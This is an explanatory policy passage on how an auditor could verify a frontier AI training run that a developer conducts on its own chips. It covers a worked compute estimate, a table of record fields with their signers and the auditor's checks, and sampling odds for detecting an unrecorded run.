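Suppose a developer trains a model on 40,000 chips of its own design for 80 days. Each chip can perform 2,300 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and its counters show 35 percent utilization. The run then takes:

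40,000 × 2,300 × 10^12 × 0.35 × 6,912,000 seconds ≈ 2.2 × 10^26 operations

Its record might look like this:

| Field | Entry | Who signs | What the auditor tests it against |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Run number and purpose** | One number for every stage; general-purpose model | Research lead | Code and saved weights from jobs picked at random |
| **Approval** | Two names, one from outside the research division, dated before the start | Both approvers | Interviews and the time stamps |
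| **Machines** | 40,000 chips, with serial numbers, at one declared site | Data center manager | A walk through the building and the manufacturer's shipping list |
| **Time** | 80 days, or 76.8 million chip-hours | Head of compute unit | Scheduling log, copied to the auditor daily |
| **Operations** | 2.2 × 10^26, in 16-bit numbers | Head of compute unit | Chip counters and the size of the model and its training data |
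| **Electricity** | 115,000 megawatt-hours | Data center manager | The utility's meter |
| **Result** | A digital fingerprint of the final weights | Head of security | The auditor's own calculation from the file |

A senior executive would sign the whole record and face prosecution for knowingly signing a false one. The daily copy of the log protects old entries, but it can't stop someone from entering false information that day. The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the file, and the code changes if anyone alters the weights. The auditor can later use it to tell whether the model the company uses or sells is the one in the record.

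The operations field allows the most revealing test. If a model has 600 billion active parameters and was trained on 50 trillion tokens, the usual rule of thumb gives 1.8 × 10^26 operations. If the counters show 2.2 × 10^26, the developer has to explain the other 4 × 10^25. The difference might come from reinforcement learning, work repeated after crashes, or a second model that the developer left out.

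To look for a run with no record, the auditor would again sample chips and hours at random. Say the company has a million chips, or 8.76 billion chip-hours a year. A hidden run of the same size would use about 0.9 percent of them. If the auditor picks 500 chip-hours at random, the chance that none of them belongs to the run is 0.9912 to the power of 500, or roughly 1 percent.

An auditor who samples the run must also be able to recognize it. If the log describes it as search-ranking experiments, she needs to be able to open the code and the saved weights to see that it isn't. The odds of sampling it also assume that she is picking from all of the company's chips. If the company has left out a building, she can't sample anything inside it, and only the shipping lists, the power bills or an employee could lead her there.

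### Is this just an audit?

When a developer runs its own compute, screening is largely an audit, because no one in this arrangement can refuse the developer access or stop the machines, as an outside supplier could.

But an auditor can check a log only if someone has kept one, so the arrangement must require that. It must also require outsiders, such as chip manufacturers and utilities, to answer the developer's auditor, since they otherwise have no obligation to. An ordinary audit of the developer's safety policies would include neither requirement.

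The label does matter when drafting a law, because a bill that required only an audit could leave out compute. To get the record described above, the bill would have to list the record's fields and specify who may test them.
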